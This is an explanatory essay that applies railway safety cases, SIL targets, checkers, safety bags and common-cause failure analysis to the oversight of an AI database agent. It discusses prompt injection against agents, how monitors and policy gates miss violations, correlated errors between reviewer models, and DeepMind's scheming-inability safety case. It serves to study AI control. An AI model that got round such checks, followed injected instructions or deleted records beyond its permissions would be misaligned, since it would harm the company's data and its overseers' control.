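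The project added an extra section to the safety case, which it called "section 2½". Section 2 of the technical safety report in EN 50129 covers the evidence that equipment works correctly. The extra section covers the uncertainties of learned components, especially dangerous malfunctions that tests have revealed and developers cannot remove. Since retraining a network to fix one mistake may cause others, the supplier may have to argue that a known fault is tolerable.

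Both companies found that assessing such a system depends less on checking it against rules and more on the assessor's expertise. Röhrig expects each new application to need its own safety argument for the foreseeable future. Two competent assessors could then reach different conclusions about the same detector and have no table of techniques for resolving the disagreement.

### How good the detector has to be

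Experts have proposed quite different targets. Thomas and Conrad cite work by Jens Braband and colleagues that set levels for individual driving functions, mostly SIL 1 or SIL 2 and in exceptional cases SIL 3. The 1% target in safe.trAIn differs in kind because it applies to each encounter with an obstacle rather than to each hour.

Meller and colleagues explain that the partners chose it because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. Safety experts traced the possible outcomes of an encounter and arrived at a failure rate of 1%, which Meller and colleagues equate with SIL 2. The match is approximate, because at exactly one encounter a year, a 1% failure rate means one miss a century, or 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour, which is just inside the SIL 1 band. The function reaches SIL 2 only if encounters are somewhat rarer.

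About 300 representative encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that a system meets a 1% target. At one encounter a year, a single train would take 300 years to collect them, and a fleet of 300 trains would take a year. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate encounters, and simulation again raises the unsolved problem of synthetic data.

Siemens Mobility had also led an earlier study, ATO-Risk, on acceptable risks for automated trains, and Meller and colleagues say its findings confirmed SIL 2. Gleirscher and colleagues cite the same study when they give SIL 3 as the strictest level that might be needed. Röhrig, whose company had taken part in the study, thought its results did not fully apply to safe.trAIn. ATO-Risk relaxes a target when other barriers reduce the risk, partly on the grounds that those barriers are tested periodically. Such tests can reveal worn-out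 parts but do little to address the systematic errors of a trained network.

Human drivers are an alternative benchmark. Thomas and Conrad say that simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours would lead to a comparatively strict target. But they also cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues, which found that drivers can avert only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Drivers often have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time.

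This figure does not mean that a detector may miss 70% of obstacles, since even a perfect detector could not prevent a collision with someone who steps out 100 m ahead of a fast train. A fair comparison would count the collisions that a driver and an automated train would each avert in the same situations. If the automated train averted more, a much stricter target could keep a safer system out of service. However, all trains that use the same neural network share its blind spots, whereas mistakes vary from driver to driver.

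### A calculation for freight trains

In June 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues argued that camera-based detection could already be certified for freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10^-7 per hour, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

The design has three modules, each with a neural network channel and a conventional image-processing channel. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes if the modules disagree. Apart from hardware faults, which hardly affect the result, the train therefore fails to react only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

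Suppose each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both channels in a module miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that the train encounters an obstacle or a degraded picture twice a day, which gives a hazard rate of

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour

This rate is about 300 times better than the target, but it depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. If one obstacle in 1,000 is undetectable to all six, perhaps a person in dark clothes in deep shadow, the rate rises to about 8 × 10^-5 per hour, roughly 800 times worse than the target. The system would meet the target only if no more than one obstacle in 830,000 were undetectable to all six.

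Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether two channels are independent. For each picture, engineers identify the pixels each channel relied on and check whether the two patterns are related. The test would reveal channels that work in the same way, but channels that rely on different pixels can still both miss a figure that barely stands out from its background.

They also proposed a way to search for kinds of obstacle that the network does not recognise. Engineers sort the pictures it recognises into classes, then draw obstacle pictures at random until every class has turned up. They then use probability theory to calculate how many more draws they would need to find a missing class of a given frequency. If none appears in those draws, they can be fairly confident that there is no such class. The method requires a large collection of obstacle pictures in realistic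 proportions, and a lack of test data delayed safe.trAIn.

The calculation shows that combining mediocre detectors could produce a very safe system if engineers can make them fail independently, but not that anyone has achieved this. According to Röhrig, safe.trAIn later considered dissimilar detection paths but did not implement them. Gleirscher and colleagues also did not calculate how often their design would stop a train unnecessarily, although avoiding unjustified emergency braking is itself a safety goal.

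Even with good numbers, the European standard EN 50129 would be an obstacle, because it accepts this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, and a neural network's errors are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore relied on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, so their conclusion holds only where an authority accepts that standard.

### AutomatedTrain in September 2026

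DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network, and eight partners chose an easier journey for their €42.6 million AutomatedTrain project, from the sidings to the first platform and back. They presented the results in September 2026 at InnoTrans, a rail trade fair in Berlin.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain*, a presentation for a fair, describes a Siemens Mireo that prepared itself for service and drove itself at up to 40 km/h, checking the track and braking or sounding its horn when necessary. The runs took place in a protected environment with a safety driver on board. A train can stop from 40 km/h in about 60 m, roughly a sixteenth of the distance it needs from 160 km/h, so these runs are weak evidence for detection at 600 m.

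The other train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, carried a Bosch obstacle detector in shadow mode, meaning the detector ran on live inputs but its outputs controlled nothing. The train collected data in a real railway environment, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland states that the driver remained responsible for watching the track.

TÜV Süd assessed the system's architecture and requirements, and the project followed the first five phases of EN 50126. Those phases end before design and implementation, so the assessment can confirm that engineers specified the system properly but not that the finished detector is safe. Neither the presentation nor Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* reports an approval for driverless passenger service. Siemens describes the project as groundwork for a later approval. Its head of rail infrastructure, Marc Ludwig, says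 the project shows that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. His claim about the technology is fair, but approval requires evidence about how often the system fails.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland also could not find a certified onboard computer on the market that was powerful enough for the job. It leaves the decision about what to do after an automatic stop to the control centre, because it considers human judgement more reliable and quicker for restarting the train.

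### From obstacles to databases

The obstacle detector has a narrow task, and braking is usually a safe response when its output is uncertain. Even so, 16 partners could not complete the safety evidence in three years. A company should therefore be sceptical of a general safety case for an agent that can do anything its user asks.

Two of the simplifications in safe.trAIn would not work for the database agent. The project treated deliberate attacks on the camera as too unlikely to matter, but any customer can try prompt injection on the agent. It also ruled out concept drift, but a company may change its definition of an active customer. An agent that still follows the old definition could delete records the company needs.

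Test data, by contrast, is much easier to obtain. The company can copy its database and plant traps in it, such as a mother and daughter with the same name and address. Because the copy contains real records, it resembles the agent's working environment more closely than a simulated person resembles a real one. The agent could attempt 300 different traps in an afternoon, and passing them all would be enough to show a failure rate below 1%. The result would cover only the kinds of trap that someone thought of.

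To keep the range of traps manageable, the company could define an operational design domain for the agent, such as merging records in the customer table with no access to payments. It could also borrow section 2½ and ask the developer for a list of dangerous errors that appeared in tests and remain despite training. If the list includes confusing test databases with production ones, the company would know to withhold access to production databases.

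## Limiting a learned component with checks and redundancy

Drivers misread signals, and signallers request routes that cross. A railway cannot assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a driver or signaller, but it can still run safely by giving the safety function to a simpler device that can overrule them. A supplier can limit a learned component in the same way.

### A veto over the driver

The interlocking overrules the signaller, since a request for a conflicting route has no effect. The European Train Control System (ETCS) overrules the driver. If d is the distance to the end of the train's movement authority and a is the deceleration its brakes can guarantee, the train can stop in time only if its speed is no higher than

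v = √(2ad)

With guaranteed braking of 1 m/s², the limit is about 160 km/h at 1,000 m from the end of the authority and 80 km/h at 250 m. The real calculation also allows for gradients, measurement errors and the time the brakes take to act.

The onboard computer enforces this limit using the train's speed, position, braking power and movement authority. It needs no information about why the train is accelerating, so it works the same way whether a person or a program is driving. Automatic train operation software, which drives trains on some ETCS lines, therefore does not need SIL 4 for speed control. A bad program can waste energy or miss the platform, but ETCS keeps the train from running past the end of its movement authority.

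The veto covers only hazards that the supervising device can detect. ETCS cannot detect a fallen tree, so the driverless train in safe.trAIn needed a learned detector with its own safety target.

### Safety bags

CENELEC's *Railway applications*, the Norwegian edition of EN 50716, describes a similar arrangement between two computers, called a safety bag. A monitor runs on an independent computer, follows a different specification, and only has to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer approaches a dangerous state, one of the two computers has to return the system to a safe state. Alcatel's Elektra interlocking, which entered service in Austria in 1989, has a monitor of this kind. One channel works out the commands for points and signals, and a second channel checks them against a separate set of safety rules.

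CENELEC recommends safety bags from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It also recommends diverse programming, which compares the outputs of separately written versions of a program, and does so more strongly at SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the system has a safe state, two versions are usually enough, because it can stop whenever they disagree. Without a safe state, it needs a majority vote or some other way of choosing an output. CENELEC warns that diverse versions "too often fail on the same inputs" and that no effective method exists for assessing how diverse they are.

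A safety bag suits a learned component better, because it can have a much shorter specification than the component it supervises. Engineers can sometimes write down what must be true before a train may act on a sign, even though nobody can write down which pixels make up a sign. They can then develop the safety bag to the required SIL in the usual way and leave the learned component uncertified.

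### Checking train signs

KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI in trains, tried this on three shunting signs. Each sign contains two semicircles, and only their angle differs. At 0° the sign (Sh0) means stop, while at 45° (Sh1) or 90° (Wn7) the train may pass, so a network that mistakes Sh0 for Sh1 could send the train into danger.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) uses a design called certified control. For every sign the network finds, the software passes the checker a "certificate" containing the original picture, the type of sign and a box around the sign. The checker crops the picture to the box and uses conventional image processing to find outlines in it. It accepts the sign only if two separate outlines have similar areas and angles, fall within set size limits, and are within 18° of the correct angle. The accepted ranges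 for the three signs do not overlap, so a stop sign can pass as Sh1 only if the measured angle is wrong by at least 27°.

To test the checker, Roßbach and Leuschel pasted altered images of signs onto pictures from drivers' cabs. This gave them 28,283 pictures with 43,638 signs, on which they ran three sizes of network:

| Network | False detections, no checker | False detections, with checker | Signs found, no checker | Signs found, with checker |
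|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but it also removed 10% to 15% of the correct ones. It took about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, less time than the network took.

The medium network had no false detections among 20,460 accepted signs. If these were independent trials, the false detection rate would be below one in 6,800 with 95% confidence. But all the pictures came from a small number of base images, so the evidence is weaker than that. Roßbach and Leuschel had also not yet verified the checker's program. And no checker of this kind can help when the network misses a sign, because there is then no certificate to check.

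### The checker on a simulated train

The KI-LOK researchers also examined the software that controls how the train moves. They modelled it with the B method, which describes a system in logic and set theory and which the railway industry has long used for safety software. The model covered a shunting yard with its points, signals, obstacles and train. They searched the model for dangerous situations with a tool called ProB and confirmed that the control software was safe, provided that the perception system made no mistakes. The safety of the whole system therefore still depends on how often perception fails, which the proof does not address.

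Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then connected the real network and checker to the model. They also added a safety shield based on a map of the signals. The shield ignores signals detected anywhere else, and stops the train if an expected signal does not appear. They ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance covered (model units) | False detections | Correct detections |
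|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |
| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |

Without either safeguard, the train was perfectly safe because it falsely detected a stop signal and halted almost immediately. With the shield in place, adding the checker removed every false detection but made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that changed from "proceed" to "stop" after the network had correctly read them as "proceed". The checker sometimes rejected the new stop signal, so the train continued under its earlier permission.

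Exempting stop signals from the check brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%. With 500 runs, the difference from 82.8% could easily be chance, so the checker added no measurable safety to the shield in this test. All these figures are far too low for a real railway, and Gruteser and colleagues attribute them to an imperfect network and missed signals.

ETCS can brake a train but cannot make it go faster, so its interventions err towards the safe state. The KI-LOK checker in the experiment, however, could also reject the message that told the train to stop. This mistake is easy to repeat elsewhere, so a company that adds a checker to an AI agent should make sure the checker cannot block a command to undo damage or revoke access.

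### Two channels and a common cause

A supplier can also have two channels do the same job. Suppose again that each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10^-5 per hour, and that the system detects any fault and reaches a safe state within an hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together at only 2 × 10^-10 per hour, because the second has to fail within an hour of the first.

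CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the draft text of the new EN 50129, defines the two parts of this hour separately. Fault detection time runs from the failure to its discovery, and negation time runs from discovery to the safe state. If the two together take half as long, the combined rate also falls by half.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. CENELEC calls these common cause failures. They add βλ to the combined rate, and this term soon dominates:

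| Share of failures in common | Combined rate per hour | Corresponding SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^-10 | Better than SIL 4 requires |
| 0.01% | 1.2 × 10^-9 | SIL 4 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10^-8 | SIL 3 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^-7 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^-6 | SIL 1 |

If 1% of failures are shared, the pair is still 100 times better than one channel but 500 times worse than calculated for independent channels. Detecting faults faster hardly helps, because the shared failures affect both channels at once. A third channel with the same weakness would not help either. The designer has to find out what the channels have in common and remove it, for example by using different technology in each.

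When a checker screens a learned component's actions, the rate of dangerous actions that get through is the rate at which the component proposes them multiplied by the fraction the checker misses. That fraction has to be measured on the component's real mistakes, because a checker may easily catch errors invented for a test and miss the ones the component makes.

### Different models, same mistakes

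A company might use a second language model to review the first one's commands. This helps less the more often both models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that graded other models overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

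Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of one Claude model interpret the same teammate's state of mind. Depending on the model, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of the overlap came from cases that were hard for every copy, and mixing different models did not remove that difficulty.

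Separately written programs can also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI coding agents and a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

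Voting still helped a lot. Ron and colleagues found that groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs per million, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs and the worst single program on 10,469. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that most of the programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, where a second program would be most useful.

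It is unclear whether better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more of their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a difference in provider, architecture or size does not ensure independent behaviour, so a reviewer from another company may not be independent.

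For the database agent, suppose the agent and the reviewer each make a destructive mistake in 1% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, one gets through in every 10,000 tasks. If the reviewer shares 30% of the agent's mistakes, one gets through in about every 330. That threefold improvement over the agent alone may justify adding a reviewer, but a program that counts the rows a command would delete is more likely to fail independently of the agent, because it does not interpret the request.

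### Limits around the database agent

The company can start with the database's permissions. If the agent has no right to delete whole tables or access payment records, the database rejects such commands no matter how the agent arrived at them.

A limit on each command is not enough. If the agent may delete up to 100 rows per command, it can delete 100,000 rows with 1,000 permitted commands. The checker therefore has to keep a running total that the agent cannot reset.

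Transactions provide a second layer of protection. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The agent can prepare a merge inside a transaction, and a separate program can then decide whether to make it final. That program could check that every order still belongs to exactly one customer and that the total value of all orders is unchanged. If a check fails, the database discards the changes. A long transaction can hold up other users, so for large jobs the company may prefer to test the changes on a copy of the database.

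This resembles a recovery block, which CENELEC recommends at every SIL. The program tests a result before passing it on, and if the test fails, it cancels the effects and tries another method. CENELEC advises against backward recovery. For a database, too, rejecting a change before anyone has used it is better than restoring a backup after new orders have arrived.

The company could also use a certificate like KI-LOK's. For each merge, the agent would submit the two record numbers and a reason that a program can verify, such as an identical tax number. The program would check that reason against both records itself. It would reject a merge of the records of a mother and daughter with the same name and address, but it would also reject a merge of two records of the same person if one lacked a tax number. The company would have to leave those duplicates in place or have someone check them.

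Deletions can wait for a person's approval. At 200 tasks a day and one minute each, approving every task would take more than three hours, and a person who approves nearly every request soon stops reading them carefully. If one task in 20 deletes anything, requiring approval only for deletions leaves ten approvals a day. The approver should see the list of affected rows that the database calculates, because the agent's own description may contain the mistake.

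These limits also reduce the amount of testing the agent needs. If they stop 99% of destructive commands, the agent needs to complete only about 2,200 test tasks without error, instead of 220,000. The company must also show that the limits work that well by testing them on about 300 representative destructive commands, all of which they must stop.

### Rules outside the model

Several research groups have built general tools for setting such limits. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm it.

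CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to defend against prompt injection. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted text, such as a customer's address field, but cannot use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. An instruction hidden in the untrusted text can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

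Later designs have also had modest drawbacks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) wrote policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and checked every tool call against them before it ran. Agents based on five small and medium-sized models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the guard explained which rule a call had broken, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. A refusal without an explanation worked less well for four of the five models. These results show that the guard enforced its policy, but it would still have allowed an action that the policy overlooked.

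In *Sapien* (2026), software generates a policy for each task before the agent starts. With these policies, the agents failed at most two more tasks out of 20. Many of the wrongly blocked actions resulted from incorrect assumptions about the data, because the policy generator had no access to the agent's environment. A company could avoid some of these errors by having its database administrator, who already knows the tables, write the rules.

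Rules can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that check a tool's inputs against the state of the database. These checks improved safety and also task success, because an action that broke the rules could corrupt the data so badly that the agent could no longer complete its task.

### Where simple rules run out

A junction is easy to supervise because a few facts, such as the position of the points and whether a section is occupied, determine whether a route is safe. KI-LOK's signs were also relatively easy to check because their shapes are standard. But a checker for "nobody is on the track" would have to solve nearly the same problem as the network it supervises.

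Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out mathematically which rules a gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce. Each violation must occur at an identifiable step, and the gate must be able to recognise that step from what it has recorded. The gate can therefore enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient. A ban on emailing personal data to outsiders depends on a judgement about the text, and any program that makes this judgement will sometimes be wrong. A company enforcing the ban has to choose between missing more violations and blocking more harmless emails. Combining several such programs cannot improve on the best trade-off that their shared information allows.

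Ray also points out that a gate's refusal changes what the agent does next. A company therefore cannot rely on logs from an unrestricted agent to predict how well a gate will work, and has to test the agent and gate together.

For the database, a rule can reject a price of €4,000 for an item that normally costs €40, but not a mistaken price of €44. The company could tighten the rules until every permitted action is safe, for instance by allowing merges only when the tax numbers match, but an ordinary script could then do most of the agent's work. A simple checker gives the least protection in cases that need judgement, which are the cases where the agent is most useful.

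### When stopping does harm

An interlocking can refuse a route at any moment because the trains can wait. For some of an agent's tasks, refusing an action is not enough. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate can block the payment, but once the money has gone, the gate cannot make the agent send the confirmation.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose the agent looks after the database at night and the disk is nearly full. The database may stop accepting orders if a checker blocks the agent from deleting old log files, but the company may lose data if the checker lets it delete the wrong files. For systems without a safe state, CENELEC suggests a majority vote among different versions, but language models share too many errors for their votes to count as independent. The company would do better to keep an administrator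 on call and leave enough free disk space that the decision can wait until the administrator answers.

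## The safety case and the conditions attached to it

A rule that an administrator must be on call protects a database only if the company follows it. Railway suppliers also depend on their customers to follow rules, so they write those rules into the safety case as conditions. If the customer ignores them, the safety case no longer holds.

### The six parts

CENELEC divides a signalling safety case into six parts. NEN (2018), the Dutch edition of EN 50129, describes each of them, and the database agent could have a counterpart for most:

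| Part | Interlocking at a country junction | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | Exact versions of the hardware, software and route table | Model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence that the supplier's quality system worked | Records of who changed the instructions and who reviewed them |
| 3. Safety management report | Safety plan, hazard log, and evidence that different people designed and checked the system | Hazard log with a named owner for each hazard |
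| 4. Technical safety report | Technical evidence that the design is safe | Test results, database permissions and automatic checks |
| 5. Related safety cases | Safety cases of the parts, and what became of their conditions | At best, the developer's system card |
| 6. Conclusion | Argument that the interlocking is adequately safe if its users follow the stated conditions | The same argument for this database |

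Most of the engineering is in the technical safety report, which has six sections of its own. The first is an introduction. In the second, which safe.trAIn's trial safety case had to extend, the supplier must show that the equipment works correctly when nothing has broken. In the third, on faults, the supplier must show that the interlocking still meets its targets when hardware fails, explain what limits the harm from an undetected design mistake, and show that parts with a lower safety integrity level (SIL) cannot make the whole system less safe.

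The fourth section covers outside influences such as heat, vibration, electrical interference and intruders. The safety case is valid only within the limits stated there. For example, signalling equipment does not normally have to work more than 1,800 m above sea level, so a line above that height may need extra evidence. This section would be hard to write for an AI agent because the outside influences include every text it reads. The fifth section lists the conditions for users, and the sixth reports the results of tests in real operation.

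At Basic Integrity, a much shorter report is enough, and BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) covers it in a separate clause. The supplier must show that the functions meet their requirements, justify their failure rates and state the conditions of use. With good backups, the database agent falls into this grade, so its safety case might need only a few pages.

### Three tiers, and the conditions passed between them

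An axle counter counts the wheels that enter and leave a section of track. The supplier does not know where railways will install the counter, so the supplier bases the generic product safety case on assumptions about the surroundings. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as interlockings for small stations, together with the procedure for adapting the design to each station. The specific application safety case covers one junction. It must show that the engineers worked from a correct track plan and that the equipment on site matches the design.

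The junction's safety case can refer to the other two without repeating their evidence or assessments, but it must address every safety-related application condition in them. These conditions are rules that the user of an approved system must follow for that system's safety case to hold.

If someone resets an axle counter to zero while a train is still in the section, the interlocking will treat the section as clear. The supplier cannot tell from its factory whether a section is empty, so it adds a condition that staff must check before resetting the counter. The designers of the generic station interlocking cannot check either, so they pass the condition on. The junction's safety case passes it to the railway, which has to put it in the signallers' instructions. At each step, the safety case must either prove that the condition has been met or pass it on explicitly.

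CENELEC requires each condition to name a recipient and at least one hazard, and to be clear enough for an auditor to check. If nobody can name the hazard, either the rule is not a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. NEN also warns against conditions that better design would have made unnecessary, that users cannot reasonably follow, or that everyone wrongly believes someone has already applied.

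### Model, agent product and installation

In AI, the model corresponds roughly to the generic product, an agent product to the generic application, and the company's installation to the specific application. The agent product adds tools, standing instructions and permission settings to the model.

The top tier, which covers generic products, is the one that fits general-purpose AI models worst. The more generic a product is, the more conditions it usually needs, because its supplier knows less about how customers will use it, and a general-purpose model is about as generic as a product can be. A complete list of conditions would be enormous, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one customer.

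CENELEC has another route that suits models better. It is meant for complex existing equipment that was not developed to railway standards, such as an ordinary industrial computer. The signalling supplier treats the equipment as a black box and identifies the dangerous failures that could appear at its boundary. For each failure, the supplier must show that it cannot credibly happen, provide a full safety demonstration, or make sure something outside the box enforces a safe state in time.

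Only the last option is realistic for a language model, and it again relies on limits such as database permissions and transaction checks. The route also requires a known failure rate, which the company would probably have to measure itself, and a plan for product changes, such as switching off automatic updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's owner may update it without giving the customer any control.

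The middle tier may be the most useful for AI. The maker of an agent product knows which tools the model can call and how the permission settings work, and many organisations use the product in similar ways. A single safety case for a shared use, such as correcting records in a customer database, could save each organisation much of the analysis.

### Two conditions for the database agent

The maker of the agent product could write two of its conditions as follows, using the fields in CENELEC's template:

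| Field | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DBA-01 | DBA-02 |
| Title | Proven backup | No stray credentials |
| Origin | Hazard analysis of the agent product | Hazard analysis of the agent product |
| Hazard | Needed data is gone and nobody can restore it | Needed data is gone and nobody can restore it; people can see data they have no right to see |
| Receiver | Database administrator | Engineer who installs the agent |
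| Text | Before giving the agent write access, and every week afterwards, restore the latest backup on a separate machine. Store backups where the agent's credentials do not work. If a restore fails, withdraw write access until one succeeds. | Run the agent on a machine that holds no passwords or access tokens except the agent's own. Limit that token to the customer table and make it expire when the task ends. |
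| Verification | Dated report comparing the restored data with totals recorded at the time of the backup | Scan of the machine for credentials; attempt to delete another table, which the database must refuse |

On a railway, the equivalent evidence would go into the specific safety case, where an independent assessor could examine it before the duty holder accepted the system. The company has no such assessor. The administrator who runs the weekly restore may be the only person who reads the report. An auditor or insurer might ask for it once a year, which is too rarely for a condition that has to hold every week.

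The agent product could enforce the second condition itself, so that customers have one less rule to remember. It would scan its machine at start-up and shut down if it found someone else's token. The first condition has to stay with the customer because the maker has no access to the company's backups, but the product could require a recent restore report before accepting write access.

Both conditions are more useful than the common advice to review an agent's work carefully. That advice doesn't specify a hazard, a recipient or a check, so an auditor could not tell whether a company had followed it.

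### The Cambrian line, October 2017

When a condition requires people to check something, the check also depends on the information they are given. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how such a check failed in Wales.

Since 2011 the Cambrian lines had used a pilot installation of ETCS Level 2, which showed speed limits on a screen in the driver's cab. Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force in October 2017, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

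Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already released for another train. The radio block centre, the computer that issues these authorities, restarted itself as a precaution, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary restrictions from its memory, and another computer, GEST, was supposed to resend them. This time GEST sent nothing, but its screen showed all the restrictions as active. The procedure was to compare the screen with a printed list, and the two matched. The signallers let trains run again at about 23:19.

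The next morning, three trains crossed the affected line without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train ran through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at roughly 80 km/h without an accident, and its driver reported that the cab display was wrong.

RAIB traced the failure to a part of GEST's software called the Operation thread. One thread communicated with the signallers' screen, another with the radio block centre, and the Operation thread carried data between them. It had stopped, probably after reading a corrupted record in GEST's own SQL database. The other two threads kept signalling every half second that their connections were working, so no alarm sounded. The screen received new data only when something changed, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. Investigators could not confirm the corruption because the staff who restored the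 service had deleted the database without saving a copy.

Engineers had designed the radio block centre to SIL 4 but GEST only to SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to compensate for GEST's lower level. The check could work only if the screen got its information by a separate path from the upload, but both paths went through the Operation thread. A single fault therefore stopped the upload and hid the failure.

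Nobody had written down that the paths must be separate. The hazard log required the screen to agree with the radio block centre, but the test for this did not cover this kind of software failure.

GEST also had no generic product safety case. Its justification relied on documents for a French high-speed line that was still under development. The safety report for the Welsh version stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that its design might change. The French project later moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart, so that track workers would not have to verify them each time. The change also happened to remove the weakness in France, but the Welsh system kept the old design.

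The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that it had not seen a full assessment of the French version, and put this in its most serious category of finding. It closed the finding after receiving a review by the French railway, SNCF, but that review predated the memory change. RAIB concluded that a rigorous generic product safety case would probably have exposed the fault.

Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo, replied that nobody could have written a safety case because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. Makers of AI agents could say the same about the models they buy. But under CENELEC's route for existing equipment, added in 2018, developers have to consider what happens when such equipment fails at its boundary. For GEST, they would have had to consider what the software does when its database returns a corrupted record.

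After the incident, staff had to verify every upload independently and check each day that trains were receiving the restrictions. RAIB recommended a technical solution at SIL 4 that would make these procedures unnecessary. Stewart (2024), writing to RAIB for the rail regulator, reports that the recommendation is closed.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Two proposals from 2024 shaped most of the later work on safety cases for AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

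- inability: the system is not capable of causing one;
- control: outside measures would stop it;
- trustworthiness: it could cause one but will not;
- deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The company with the database agent cannot argue that the agent is unable to cause harm, because it has given the agent the power to delete records. It would have to rely mainly on control.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and regulators could use them to check compliance. The format also lets developers choose methods that suit a particular system.

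The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since produced a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and a sketch of a control argument. Mylius later used STPA to analyse the scenario in that sketch. Anthropic published three sketches for models with more dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these.

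Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but could not tell whether it had informed the release decision or was only a research exercise. The argument also left unclear whether "the model" included its tools and memory, what counted as severe harm, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In a railway safety case, the system definition and the operating limits would have to settle most of these points.

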